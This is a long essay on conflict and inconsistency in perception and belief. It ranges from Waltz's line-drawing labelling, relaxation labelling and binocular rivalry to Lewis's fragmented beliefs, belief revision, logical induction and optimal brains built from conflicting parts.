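Waltz then made the labels more detailed by adding cracks and shadows and recording whether an edge separates two objects and how the light falls on each side of it. By Mackworth's count, this raised the number of line labels from 4 to 53. The added detail made the drawings less ambiguous, because a detailed label places tighter limits on the labels its neighbours can have. Waltz writes that he was "amazed" when the filter found a unique label for every line in the first few scenes he tried. In harder scenes a few lines stayed ambiguous, and he could not decide about some of those himself. The filter had kept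 readings that belonged to no complete interpretation when it used the cruder labels, but with the more detailed ones it kept, in every case he tried, exactly the readings that an exhaustive tree search would have kept. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of lines.

Much of the conflict between local readings came from describing the edges too crudely, and it went away when Waltz described them better. This is a problem for the view that such conflict is built into seeing.

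When several readings survived, Waltz's program kept them all. He called this tolerance for ambiguity central to the program's approach, which was to eliminate impossible readings rather than pick the most probable one. If someone needed a single answer, optional rules could choose one, for instance by preferring convex objects to concave ones or fewer objects to more. These rules do act as an arbiter, and they can be wrong. In one of Waltz's drawings, the preference for convex objects produces a block with nothing holding it up.

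Filtering also has limits that better labels do not remove. Rosenfeld, Hummel and Zucker (1976), in *Scene Labeling by Relaxation Operations*, describe three objects that can each have one of two labels. The first object must match the second, the second must match the third, and the first and third must differ. Each label on each object is compatible with some label on each of the others, so the filter removes nothing, yet no complete labelling exists. Kirousis, in *On Effectively Labeling Planar Projections of Polyhedra*, recalls a proof with Christos Papadimitriou that deciding whether a drawing has a consistent labelling is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large drawing. Waltz's filter can leave exponentially many combinations to try. A drawing can also pass every local test without showing a possible solid. For example, two flat faces may meet along two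 different lines in the drawing, although two planes can meet along only one. Ordinary drawings are easier to label. Kirousis shows that labelling takes time proportional to the size of the drawing if the program is given, for each fork, one line that is not an outline, and this information can usually be found from the drawing itself.

### Two cubes in one drawing

The four readings of the solid cube had the cube itself in common. The Necker cube, which the Swiss crystallographer Louis Albert Necker described in 1832, has readings that share much less. It is a drawing of a wire cube with all twelve edges visible, and it looks like two overlapping squares with their corners joined. Either square can be the front, and most people who look at the drawing for a while see it flip from one arrangement to the other.

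A wire cube can be labeled with a simpler scheme than Huffman's and Clowes's, which is for solid objects that hide what is behind them. The simpler scheme labels each of the cube's eight corners "near" or "far". Corners of the same square in the drawing must have the same label, and corners joined by a line between the two squares must have different labels. Of the 2⁸, or 256, ways to label the corners, only two obey these rules, and they are exact opposites. A filter cannot remove any labels, because both labels at every corner are compatible with some label at each neighboring corner. Once one corner's label is fixed, however, the rules determine the other seven.

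Each reading is complete and consistent, and looking more closely at the drawing gives no reason to prefer one. Choosing between them requires something outside the drawing, such as a shadow, a touch, or a habit of seeing boxes from above. Minsky and Papert give a milder example of this ambiguity, in which identical squares look like diamonds in one row and squares in another because the viewer uses the direction of the row as each figure's axis.

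### Edges that adjust to their neighbours

Real photographs rarely let a computer sort interpretations into possible and impossible. A slight highlight along an edge may suggest that the edge is convex without proving it. Rosenfeld, Hummel and Zucker, at the University of Maryland, wanted a method that could use such hints. They first ran a version of Waltz's filter on all the objects in a scene at once, then replaced "possible" and "impossible" with weights. This method is known as relaxation labelling.

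Their early attempts at this had faults. In one version the weights could fall but never rise. In another, which treated the weights as probabilities and changed them by a linear rule, the result often came out the same whatever the starting values were, so the evidence from the picture had no effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this with a nonlinear rule. For each label of an object,

new p = p × (1 + q) ÷ (the sum of p × (1 + q) over all of that object's labels).

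Here p is the label's current probability, and q is the support it gets from neighbouring objects. One neighbour's support is the sum of the probabilities of its labels, each multiplied by a compatibility between −1 and +1. With several neighbours, q is a weighted average of their support. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take two neighbouring edges that ought to be of the same kind, so that agreement counts +1 and disagreement −1. Each starts at 0.6 convex and 0.4 concave. The support for "convex" at either edge is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the support for "concave" is −0.2. The new probability of "convex" is therefore

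0.6 × 1.2 ÷ (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72 ÷ 1.04 = 0.69.

Another round gives 0.84, and the one after that 0.96. In this example each round squares the odds, which start at 1.5 to 1 and go to 2.25 to 1 and then to about 5 to 1. Even edges that start at 0.51 are above 0.99 after seven rounds.

These two edges were never in conflict, since both were more likely convex than concave from the start. If one edge instead starts at 0.8 convex and the other at 0.4, both are at 0.73 after one round and 0.88 after two, so the edge with the weaker evidence has switched from probably concave to probably convex. If they start at 0.6 and 0.4, the evidence is equally strong in opposite directions. Both edges move to exactly 0.5 after one round and stay there, because squaring odds of 1 to 1 leaves them unchanged. The rule can therefore settle an unequal conflict, but it turns an evenly balanced one into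 a permanent tie. A little random noise or a slight built-in preference for convex edges would break the tie, but the rule includes neither. A Necker cube whose corners all start at 0.5 would stay undecided for the same reason.

### Uncertainty is not the same as conflict

Minsky was thinking about problems of this kind when he wrote in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) that seeing is an extended process in which wrong first impressions have to be revised. He wanted a theory of vision to answer, among other questions, "How does one resolve inconsistencies?" It is easy to argue from this that conflict is necessary. Local evidence supports incompatible readings, and no junction or edge has enough information to choose between them, so any system that reports a single scene must first have had a conflict and resolved it.

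Someone who thinks in probabilities will object to the word "conflict". A Bayesian observer assigns probabilities to the possible scenes and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. When it looks at a Necker cube, it can give each reading a probability of one half. It is then uncertain but does not contradict itself, just as a person can give a tossed coin an even chance of landing heads without self-contradiction. *Uncertainty* is a single state in which confidence is divided among several alternatives, whereas conflict needs at least two parts that disagree.

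Suppose that the two edges must be of the same kind, that both kinds were equally likely beforehand, and that each edge's 0.6 probability of being convex comes from an independent piece of evidence. The correct probability that both are convex is then 0.69, which is what relaxation gives after one round. A Bayesian observer would stop there. Relaxation goes on to 0.84 and 0.96 by counting the same evidence again, so its later rounds are closer to choosing an interpretation than to learning anything about the edges.

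Settling on one interpretation too early can lead to a worse action. Suppose a robot hand is about to grip the edge, and wrongly treating it as convex would do three times as much damage as wrongly treating it as concave. If the probability that the edge is convex is 0.69, treating it as convex has an expected damage of 0.31 × 3, or about 0.9, compared with 0.69 for treating it as concave. The hand should therefore treat the edge as concave even though it is probably convex. If the vision system had reported only the most probable scene, it would have discarded the probabilities needed to make that choice. A vision system has to help the agent choose one action, and a set of probabilities is often better for that than a single scene. The argument for conflict relied on the assumption that the system has to report a single scene.

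This objection is strong against the claim that conflict is necessary, but weaker against the claim that conflict is useful to a bounded agent. A computer can list and weigh all 262,144 labellings of a drawing with nine lines, but a drawing with thirty lines has more than a billion billion. An agent with limited time needs a shortcut, and letting neighbouring parts correct one another is a good one. Waltz's original tree search is another way to find consistent labellings. It is often slower, but it doesn't need parts that disagree, because a single process tries one reading at a time, like Newell's lone explorer.

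### One score for the whole picture

Another objection is that the parts disagree without being in any deeper conflict. Two of the inventors of relaxation labelling later developed a theory of what the method is meant to achieve. They found that, under certain conditions, a labelling has a single overall score, roughly the average agreement between neighbours, and they derived a new updating rule that increases this score. The main condition is symmetry, meaning that the support one label gives another must equal the support it gets back.

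In the example with two edges, the original rule also raises such a score. If the score is the expected agreement between the edges, it rises from 0.04 to 0.15, then 0.45, on its way to 1. From outside, the process looks like one agent improving one number. The edges' readings are incompatible for a while, but neither edge has an aim that the other frustrates. Phil Goetz uses a similar score to measure conflict between values, where it is less obvious that everything serves one aim.

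Two edges can truly conflict if the support between them is not symmetric. Suppose one edge gains support by matching its neighbour, while the neighbour gains support by being different. If both start at 0.6 convex, both are at 0.16 after four rounds and above 0.99 after another four. The swings widen and never stop as each edge undoes what the other has done, and no single score rises throughout. A designer would have no reason to build a vision system this way, because whether two lines fit together does not depend on which one is checked first. So perception provides many examples of parts that reach incompatible conclusions, but it is unlikely to provide examples of parts with incompatible goals.

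However, the score has two equally high peaks, one with both edges convex and one with both concave, and it is flat at the exact tie between them. A system climbing the score could reach either peak, depending on where it starts or what nudges it off the tie. A unified aim can therefore leave a choice open, as it does for Ruth when her chance of finishing the report is exactly 80%.

### Networks that answer in one pass

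Researchers no longer build vision systems by listing the legal readings of a fork. That method depended on clean drawings. *Line Labeling and Junction Labeling* explains one problem with greyscale images, which is that junctions of different types can look much alike, so a program that has to classify them first will often start from a mistake. The paper's remedy was to label the lines and junctions together in a coupled probabilistic system. Modern neural networks learn the whole task from examples. A network can label every pixel in a photograph in one pass, without proposing a reading and then revising it.

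If conflict resolution means a visible back-and-forth, these networks do without it, and the claim that every vision system must negotiate is false. A defender of Minsky can answer that the negotiation happens inside the network. Its layers combine evidence for and against each label, and the last step usually converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a gain for one label is a loss for the rest. This is a kind of competition, but the same arithmetic would describe a Bayesian observer who was merely uncertain, so it doesn't show that the network contains rival parts. To show that, someone would have to find components that support incompatible readings of the same picture, and then show that changing one of them changes which reading wins.

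Ambiguous figures are a natural test because the picture does not favour one answer. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested twelve models that handle both pictures and text on 29 such figures. Most of the models strongly preferred one reading of a figure, and often not the one people see first. Changes in brightness or tint rarely altered the preference, although rotation sometimes did. Changing the wording of the question affected the answers more than changing the picture did, so the models' choice between readings seems to have depended largely on language. Vision models have improved a great deal since 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also can't show whether a model had an internal conflict, because a steady preference could come from a conflict that always ends the same way or from no conflict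 at all.

### When each eye sees something different

Human vision gives better evidence of a contest. If each eye gets a different picture in the same place, people usually see one picture for a few seconds, then the other, and so on for as long as they keep looking, rather than a stable mixture of the two. Psychologists call this binocular rivalry. It goes beyond the ambiguity of the Necker cube, a single drawing that fits two scenes, because no ordinary scene would give the two eyes such different pictures.

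The competition seems to be at least partly between coherent patterns rather than between the eyes. Kovács, Papathomas and colleagues (1996), in *When the Brain Changes Its Mind*, tested this by cutting up two pictures, one of them a monkey's face, and showing each eye a patchwork of pieces from both. If the eyes took turns, people would see one patchwork and then the other. Most observers instead had periods of seeing a whole picture, which required combining pieces from both eyes. Pieces that fitted together came to be seen together, whichever eye they came from, much as compatible labels strengthen each other in relaxation.

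This is conflict in a fuller sense than anything in Waltz's filter, because two patterns exclude each other from view and the excluded one returns even though the evidence has not changed. The conflict does not follow Minsky's principle of noncompromise, since the two patterns keep alternating and no third one takes over.

Even so, rivalry may be a way of handling uncertainty. Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Multistability and Perceptual Inference*, proposed that the brain explores the possible interpretations one at a time and spends more time on the more probable ones. On that view, the alternation is how a Bayesian observer would behave if it could consider only one scene at a time. The switching between the monkey and the other picture would come from a limit on how the brain represents probabilities, and an observer without that limit could keep both pictures in mind and assign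 a probability to each.

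## Contradictory beliefs and David Lewis's map of Princeton

People can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, whereas they notice within seconds when two pictures compete for their attention. David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton University, gives an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street, the main street in town, ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

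Lewis's three beliefs were inconsistent even though each was only approximate, because by "roughly" he means to within 20 degrees. If the street is at most 20 degrees off east-west and the railway at most 20 degrees off north-south, their directions differ by at least 50 degrees, but roughly parallel lines differ by at most 20. Any two of the beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

### Why Lewis did not believe everything

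In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone accepts both "Nassau Street runs east–west" and "Nassau Street does not run east–west". The first sentence implies that either Nassau Street runs east–west or pigs can fly, since an "or" sentence is true if one of its halves is. The second sentence rules out the half about the street, so pigs can fly. The same steps would prove any other sentence. Anything also follows from Lewis's three beliefs, because the first two imply that the street and the railway are not parallel, which contradicts the third.

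But Lewis did not believe that pigs can fly. Some logicians conclude from cases like this that the classical rules are wrong. These logicians allow a sentence to be both true and false, in which case the last step of the proof can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Lewis rejected this view. He was certain that no truth has a true negation, but conceded that he could not defend this to someone who doubted it.

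Lewis's own explanation leaves logic unchanged and divides his beliefs into overlapping fragments, where "different fragments came into action in different situations". The belief about the street's direction belonged to one fragment and the belief about the railway's direction to another, while the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. Each fragment was consistent, so Lewis could reason freely within it without reaching an absurdity. He only had to avoid combining premises from different fragments. Even inferring "A and B" from "A" and "B" is unsafe for such a person. Lewis believed each of his three sentences without ever believing all three joined by "and".

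Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how Lewis would have behaved. If someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. If someone asks him on the train, he points along the tracks. In both places he thinks that he would get from the street to the railway by walking at right angles to them. Egan borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin and compares Lewis's beliefs to an atlas. On one page the street and the railway both run east–west, and on another they both run north–south.

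Egan argues that a single contradictory map would not explain what Lewis did, though it may seem a simpler account. Lewis behaved as if he had one ordinary map when he was on the street and a different ordinary map when he was on the train. It is hard to say how someone who believed in a geometrically impossible town would walk around it, but Lewis did not choose directions at random or start reading about strange geometries.

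These fragments support conclusions that Lewis could not adopt together, so they are in internal conflict in the broad sense. They did not compete, though, because his location determined which one he used. The contradiction lasted because he never used them together. Once he did, he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest. Both of his beliefs about compass directions were wrong, and of the three beliefs he kept only the one that the fragments shared. An agent that kept its fragments apart to avoid conflict would have kept both mistakes.

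Separate fragments can also guide a person at the same time. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about a student, here called Ron, who plays excellent chess but is terrible at explaining it. Ron sits in a common room winning his own game while giving his classmates sincere but awful advice about theirs. One set of beliefs explains his moves and another explains his advice, and the two would interfere with each other only if Ron had to follow his own advice.

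### Are the fragments real?

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments merely redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain. He says that calling a fragment active means only that the person is acting on it. Saying that Lewis points across the street because his east–west fragment is active then means little more than that he acts as if the street runs east–west whenever he is disposed to act that way.

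Norby also doubts that fragments match any division psychologists have found in memory. He imagines someone who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses are not arachnids (the group that includes spiders), and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may remind this person of facts about octopuses without bringing spiders to mind. Yet there is evidence that a single memory system handles knowledge of all animals, so the contradiction would lie within one system. Whether a memory comes back depends on factors such as how recently the person recalled it and what cues are present.

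Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, defend a more modest version of the idea. They use a table to describe a person, listing the information the person can use straight away in each kind of situation. One of their examples is Jack, who can say where Beatrice Ogden lives if he hears her name, but cannot produce her name if he hears her apartment number. The table doesn't describe how Jack's brain works. Elga and Rayo think it still explains something, as long as its rows are broad enough to show a pattern in what Jack does, rather than just listing his actions occasion by occasion.

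This is a reasonable answer to the charge of triviality. Lewis's case is good evidence that one person's beliefs can contradict each other, but it gives little support to Minsky's picture of a mind made up of rival parts, because a memory that comes back when the right cue is present is not a subagent pushing for its own conclusion.

Elga and Rayo also give an example that suggests why any limited memory would have this weakness. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse phone books", which list people in order of their telephone numbers. An ordinary phone book contains the same listings, but finding out whose number is 545-3899 means reading through hundreds of pages. Arranging information for one purpose makes it harder to use for another. It can also hide mistakes. If an ordinary phone book gives Mr Adams and Ms Young the same number, nobody is likely to notice, because the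 two entries are hundreds of pages apart. In a reverse phone book they would be next to each other.

### The cost of checking

An agent can't rule out contradictions by comparing each new belief with each of its old ones, because beliefs can be consistent in pairs but inconsistent as a group, as Lewis's were. An agent with a thousand beliefs would have to check about half a million pairs, about 166 million groups of three, and then larger groups.

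One method that is sure to work is a truth table. It lists every way in which a set of basic statements could be true or false, and shows whether any of them makes all the agent's beliefs true. Each extra statement doubles the number of lines, so a table for *n* independent statements has 2ⁿ lines. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how far an ideal computer could get with this method. It checks one line in the time that light takes to cross a proton, which comes to about 2.9 × 10²³ lines a second, and it has been running since the Big Bang, which Cherniak put at 20 billion years ago. The number of lines it could have checked by now is

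(2 × 10¹⁰ years) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds a year) × (2.9 × 10²³ lines a second) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁴¹.

A table for 137 statements has about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, so the computer would have had just enough time to finish it. A table for 138 has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, more than it could check. Cosmologists now think the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, which lowers the limit only to 136. A computer a thousand times faster could manage only ten more statements.

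People have far more beliefs than that. Cherniak guessed that an adult has about 100,000 items of general knowledge and more than two million memories of particular events. He got the second figure by supposing that a person learns something new every waking minute for seventy years and forgets nine tenths of it.

A truth table is a very inefficient way to check beliefs, however. Beliefs about streets seldom affect beliefs about octopuses, so an agent can check them in smaller groups, and well-designed programs can skip most of the table's lines. Computer scientists call this task the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the everyday example of checking whether the requirements for a conference timetable are consistent. Programs can solve many very large problems of this kind, but, as with labelling line drawings,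 no known method is always fast. Beliefs that use words like "every" and "some" in complicated ways are even harder to check, because the logician Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can always determine whether one such statement follows from others. Cherniak points out that the perfectly rational agent of many philosophical theories would have to do what Church proved no algorithm can do.

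So a bounded agent cannot always check that its beliefs are consistent, but they can still be consistent. If all of an agent's beliefs are true, they are consistent whether or not anyone checks. An agent can also arrange its beliefs so that certain contradictions cannot occur. If Lewis had drawn one map of Princeton to scale and taken all his beliefs about directions from it, those beliefs could not have contradicted each other. But he would have had to decide where to draw the railway before he knew which way it ran, and a wrong guess would have affected everything he drew around it.

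To conclude that an agent will have contradictory beliefs, we must also assume that it learns from sources that are sometimes wrong and that it often has to act before it can compare them. Both assumptions are true of people and of any robot that relies on cameras. In earlier work that Elga and Rayo mention, Egan suggested that such agents may need fragments in practice, because they believe what they seem to see even though their senses are imperfect. If every belief affected every other, one misread street sign could spoil the whole map. This is a good argument that fragments are useful. It also implies that any agent that knows a lot is very likely to have some contradictory beliefs, although an agent could reduce the risk by believing very little.

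### Minsky's case against consistency

Minsky argued in 1974 that consistency is not "necessary or even desirable in a developing intelligent system". He thought that what matters is how a thinker deals with conflict and learns from mistakes. The argument appears in an appendix to his paper on frames, which are remembered outlines of typical situations that people adapt to understand new ones.

Minsky was attacking a way of building AI in which a program stores its knowledge as a list of true statements and applies general rules of inference to them. Adding a statement to such a program can produce new conclusions but can never remove old ones. His example is nearness. It seems right that if A is near B, and B is near C, then A is near C. But a program that applies this rule without limit will conclude that everything is near everything else, and no added statement will stop it. He wanted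 to be able to give the program advice about the rule itself, such as not to use it more than three times in a row without a good excuse.

Minsky also took Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that enforcing consistency limits what a system can do. The theorem does imply that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some truths unproved. But giving up consistency does not help, because in classical logic an inconsistent set of axioms proves every statement, including the false ones. Minsky needed some way for a thinker to have contradictory beliefs without drawing every conclusion from them.

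In *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980), Minsky supposed that every child must once have reasoned that ten is almost eleven, that eleven is almost twelve, and so on up to a hundred, so ten must be almost a hundred. Each step seems fine, but the conclusion is absurd. Minsky thought that nobody could repair common-sense reasoning in general, so each person has to build up a collection of censors that block the kinds of mistake they have already made. He guessed that a person might need millions of them.

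A crude censor suppresses a bad thought after it occurs. A better one learns to recognise the states of mind that usually come before the bad thought, and redirects thinking in time to prevent it. To learn this, it needs a record of what was happening just before the mistake. Minsky imagines a "B-brain" that monitors an "A-brain" much as the A-brain monitors the outside world. The B-brain only has to detect that the A-brain is confused or going round in circles, as people do when they first try to work out whether "this statement is false" is true. It can do this without understanding what the A-brain is thinking about.

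Minsky argued for correcting mistakes in this piecemeal way. A child who wants a sibling's toy will first try to grab it. If the parents object, the child should learn not to grab toys from siblings, but should not learn to stop taking things in general, because that would leave the child helpless. Minsky thought it was usually better to keep a useful general rule and remember the exception than to change the rule because of one bad result.

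Minsky gives no experimental evidence for any of this, and his claim that laughter helps censors to learn is a guess. But if he is right about censors, he is closer to his opponents than the 1974 appendix suggests, since censors suppress inconsistency. They still disagree about how much has to be consistent. A logician wants a whole set of statements to be consistent before relying on any of it. Minsky thinks that people find "islands" within which ordinary reasoning is safe, and learn the limits of these islands, often by reasoning beyond them. A person keeps the beliefs that led to the absurd conclusion about ten and a hundred, but learns not to follow them too far.

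The theory also gives conflict a role in learning to think. A censor cannot block a mistake until the person has made it or heard a joke about it. Each conflict may be temporary, but someone who keeps learning will keep running into new ones. In a note to the essay, Minsky speculates that reasoning may have developed from simple mechanisms that settled conflicts between parts of the mind.

### Tracing a contradiction to its source

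Censors leave the contradictory beliefs in place, but an agent could instead try to find out which is wrong. In the jokes essay, Minsky asks what a person should do when a long-held belief turns out to be false, and whether to erase everything deduced from it. He thinks there is no simple rule, but he refers readers to work by Jon Doyle, a student at MIT who was developing a method for computers.

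Doyle's (1979) truth maintenance systems store each belief together with the reasons for it. Some beliefs are assumptions, which the system accepts unless it has a reason to reject them. When the system finds a contradiction, it traces the recorded reasons back to the assumptions behind the contradiction and withdraws one of them, along with any beliefs that have no other support. It also records that those assumptions cannot all hold together, so that it will not combine them again. This record works much like one of Minsky's censors.

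Suppose a program of this kind has Lewis's three beliefs. It has assumed that the street runs east–west and the railway north–south, and it has observed that they are parallel. When it finds that these beliefs conflict, it traces the contradiction to the two assumptions and withdraws one, say the one about the street. It can then deduce that the street runs north–south, like the railway. Its beliefs are now consistent but still wrong, because both lines run northeast–southwest. The method can identify the suspect beliefs, but the program needs more evidence to find out which of them are false. The method also cannot begin until some part of the program notices the contradiction, and Lewis had not noticed his.

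The philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Peter Gärdenfors and the logician David Makinson took a more abstract approach in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), which sets out how a rational agent should change its beliefs, whatever mechanism produces the change. Their theory is known as AGM, after their initials, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes it in detail. In AGM, an agent that learns something new first gives up enough old beliefs that the rest are consistent with it, then adds it. Logicians call the first step contraction and the two steps together revision. The theory requires the agent to accept the new statement, to end up with consistent beliefs if that statement is consistent, and to give up no more than it has to.

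Suppose Lewis at first believes only that the street runs east–west and the railway north–south. He concludes that they are not parallel, and then learns that they are. To accept this, he has to give up at least one of his beliefs about directions. The theory lets him rank his beliefs by how useful or informative they are, which Gärdenfors called their *entrenchment*, and give up the less entrenched one. If he ranks them equally, he can give up both and keep only what would be true whichever one he dropped. He would then believe that the street and the railway either both run east–west or both run north–south, which is still false. The theory also allows him to be more cautious and drop this belief too, but it gives him no reason to.

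Truth maintenance clearly resolves conflicts rather than avoiding them, because it starts only after a contradiction has appeared. AGM is harder to classify. The agent gives up the old belief before adding the new one, so it never believes both and, formally, is never in conflict with itself. But the new information does conflict with what the agent believed, and the theory resolves that conflict with a ranking fixed in advance, much as a robot builder decides beforehand which behaviour overrides which.

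It can do this only because it describes an agent that already believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an unrealistic idealisation. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested that the theory is about what people are committed to believing, which may be much more than they actually believe. On this reading, Lewis was committed to believing everything, including that pigs can fly. So was anyone else with contradictory beliefs, whatever those beliefs were about. The theory gives all such people the same set of beliefs, so it cannot describe what was distinctive about Lewis's mistake or explain how he found his way around.

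A prompt can contradict what an AI language model learned in training, which raises the practical question of whether new information should always replace old. The model should usually rely on a recent news article that names a new prime minister, but not on a prompt that says the Sun goes round the Earth. A rule that always favoured the prompt, or always favoured training, would get one of these cases wrong. Even when a model uses a correction from a prompt, its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change. Unless some other part of the system saves the correction, the model may give the old name in its next conversation. This is a little like Lewis's situation, with the conversation in place of the street or the train.

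### A market in mathematical statements

All these methods treat a belief as something an agent either has or lacks. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used degrees of confidence instead. They wanted to know how confident a computer should be in mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove or disprove.

In their system, the computer's confidence in a statement is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. A price of 70 cents means the computer is 70% confident. Each day, simple programs called traders place bets based on the prices, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The computer is a logical inductor if no trader that can compute its bets reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

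This one condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose the price of a statement stayed at 70 cents and the price of its negation at 50 cents. Every day, a trader could sell a share in each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the two shares would pay out a dollar, so the trader would make 20 cents a day. Similarly, if a price kept falling below 40 and rising above 60 cents, a trader could profit without end by buying low and selling high. Neither can go on forever in a logical inductor, so each price must eventually settle, and the final prices of a statement and its negation must add up to a dollar.

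Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if the computer could run for ever, its beliefs would become perfectly consistent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, compares the proof to a "Dutch book" argument, in which someone whose odds do not fit together accepts bets that are certain to lose money overall. For example, if one statement implies another, the first cannot end up with a higher price than the second. An earlier method by Abram Demski would also become consistent if it ran for ever. The main advantage of logical induction is that its prices become reasonable before the proofs are available.

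On any given day, however, the prices may still contradict each other, partly because the computer has had limited time and partly because no program can give every statement of arithmetic a price that agrees with the axioms. If a program could give a dollar to each statement that the axioms prove and nothing to each one that they disprove, anyone could separate the two groups by checking which prices were above 50 cents, and logicians have shown that no program can separate them. So a computer that has an opinion about every statement of arithmetic will always be wrong, by the standards of its own axioms, about some of them. This comes closer than Cherniak's calculation to showing that inconsistency is unavoidable, because a faster computer would not help. An agent can still avoid inconsistency by having no opinion about most statements.

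This doesn't mean that the agent must have parts that disagree. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed contains many traders, which often bet against each other, and it sets its prices so that together they can gain almost nothing. The traders are subagents in conflict, and the prices resolve that conflict. But the definition of a logical inductor requires only that no trader could exploit the prices, however the computer arrives at them. A program with no traders inside it would qualify if its prices met this requirement.

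## An optimal brain made of conflicting parts

The traders inside Garrabrant's algorithm conflict with one another, but a program without them might set its prices just as well. Livnat, a biologist, and Pippenger, a mathematician, asked whether the best available design for an animal could ever include internal conflict.

Animals often seem torn between motives. When a male stickleback, a small fish that defends a territory, meets a neighbour at the boundary, it may alternate between attacking and retreating, or do neither and dig in the sand. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made this behaviour famous, along with the way herring gulls tear up grass during border disputes. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which draw on a textbook by Konrad Lorenz, list three things that can happen when two motives are active at once. The animal may combine the two movements, alternate between them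 as each motive inhibits the other, or do something apparently irrelevant, which biologists call a displacement activity. Displacement activities look a lot like Minsky's principle of noncompromise, since two evenly matched urges block each other and a third takes over.

This is puzzling if natural selection shaped the whole animal for one purpose, leaving descendants. A stickleback that digs neither drives off its rival nor escapes. A fish that judged its chances and acted at once should have more offspring, so over many generations its descendants should replace those that hesitate.

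Livnat and Pippenger argue that physical limits can make a brain with "selfish" parts the best available, even though the whole brain serves one purpose. So conflict among the parts does not show that selection acted on them separately.

One example is enough to prove that an optimal system can have conflicting parts. The example needs a task, a limit, and a system that does the task as well as any system within that limit can, even though its parts conflict. Other tasks and limits may still favour a design without conflict. The limit is the most important assumption, because without it an animal could work out the best action in every situation and take it.

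### A fish with two cells

A simplified, made-up example that is not from their paper shows how a limit can have this effect. Each morning, a fish either swims out to feed or stays in the weeds. Staying scores 0, and swimming out scores the value of the food minus the level of danger. The food's value is 1, 5 or 7, the danger level is 0, 3 or 6, and all nine combinations are equally common.

| Score for swimming out | Danger 0 | Danger 3 | Danger 6 |
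|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Food 5 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Food 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A fish that could compare the two numbers would swim out in the six cases with a positive score. Over nine mornings, one of each kind, it would earn 20 points.

Suppose the fish has one cell that senses food and another that senses danger. Each cell can only fire or stay silent, so it must treat two of its three levels alike. The fish can use any fixed rule to turn the two signals into a decision. Checking every possibility shows that the best arrangement earns 19 points and is unique, except for versions that swap the meanings of firing and silence. In this arrangement, the food cell fires at 5 or 7, the danger cell fires at 3 or 6, and the fish swims out unless only the danger cell fires.

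On four of the nine mornings both cells fire, one signalling the fish to go out and the other to hide. The rule then follows the food cell. That is usually right, but when food is 5 and danger is 6, the fish swims out and loses a point. The food cell's signal has then harmed the fish as a whole, yet no other fish with two such cells does better overall.

If both cells could signal all three levels, the fish could compare food and danger properly and earn the full 20 points without conflicting parts. Finer signals from only one cell would leave it at 19. The reports "food is 5" and "danger is 6" don't conflict, because both are true, and the fish only needs to subtract one from the other. It could still have conflicting parts, but they wouldn't raise its score.

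Tightening the limit also removes the conflict. A fish with room for only one cell should keep the food cell and swim out whenever it fires, which earns 18 points. That cell has no other cell to conflict with. So the fish with the smallest and largest brains can both do without conflict, and only the one in between has it. This counts against arguing that every physical agent must be in conflict with itself just because every physical agent has limits.

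Real brains need energy and time to work. Finer signals gain the fish one point over nine mornings, so if running them uses more than a point's worth of energy and time, selection will favour the cruder brain. *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation* (2024) makes the related point that brains in general usually can't calculate optimally and must approximate, and that no extra complexity can take an animal past the maximum fitness its habitat allows.

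### Do the cells have different aims?

The food cell behaves as if every trip lost the fish 3 points, whatever the danger. On that description, it has its own narrow aim and the danger cell has another. But its behavior fits equally well with serving the whole fish while sensing only food. The food cell's signal makes a difference only when the danger cell fires, and on those mornings the danger averages 4.5, which is less than food worth 5 or 7 but more than food worth 1. A cell serving the whole fish would therefore fire on exactly the same mornings. The danger cell's signal makes a difference only when food is worth 1, so for the good of the fish it should fire when the danger is 3 or 6, as it already does.

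In any optimal system, no change to one part within the limit would improve the whole. Each part of an optimal brain therefore does as much for the whole as the limit and the other parts allow. Livnat and Pippenger put "selfish" in quotation marks, and a part can be selfish only in the sense that its behaviour also fits some narrower aim.

An experiment could test whether the conflict is in the fish or is only an observer's invention. Suppose the fish moves to a pond where danger is always 6, and its cells can learn. If a food cell's learning depended on food minus a fixed 3 points, it would keep firing when food is 5, and the fish would lose a point each time. If its learning depended on the fish's total score, it would come to fire only when food is 7. In the first case, the narrow aim is a fact about how the cell works. Both kinds of cell behave alike in the old pond, so the fish's optimal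 behavior there can't show which kind it has.

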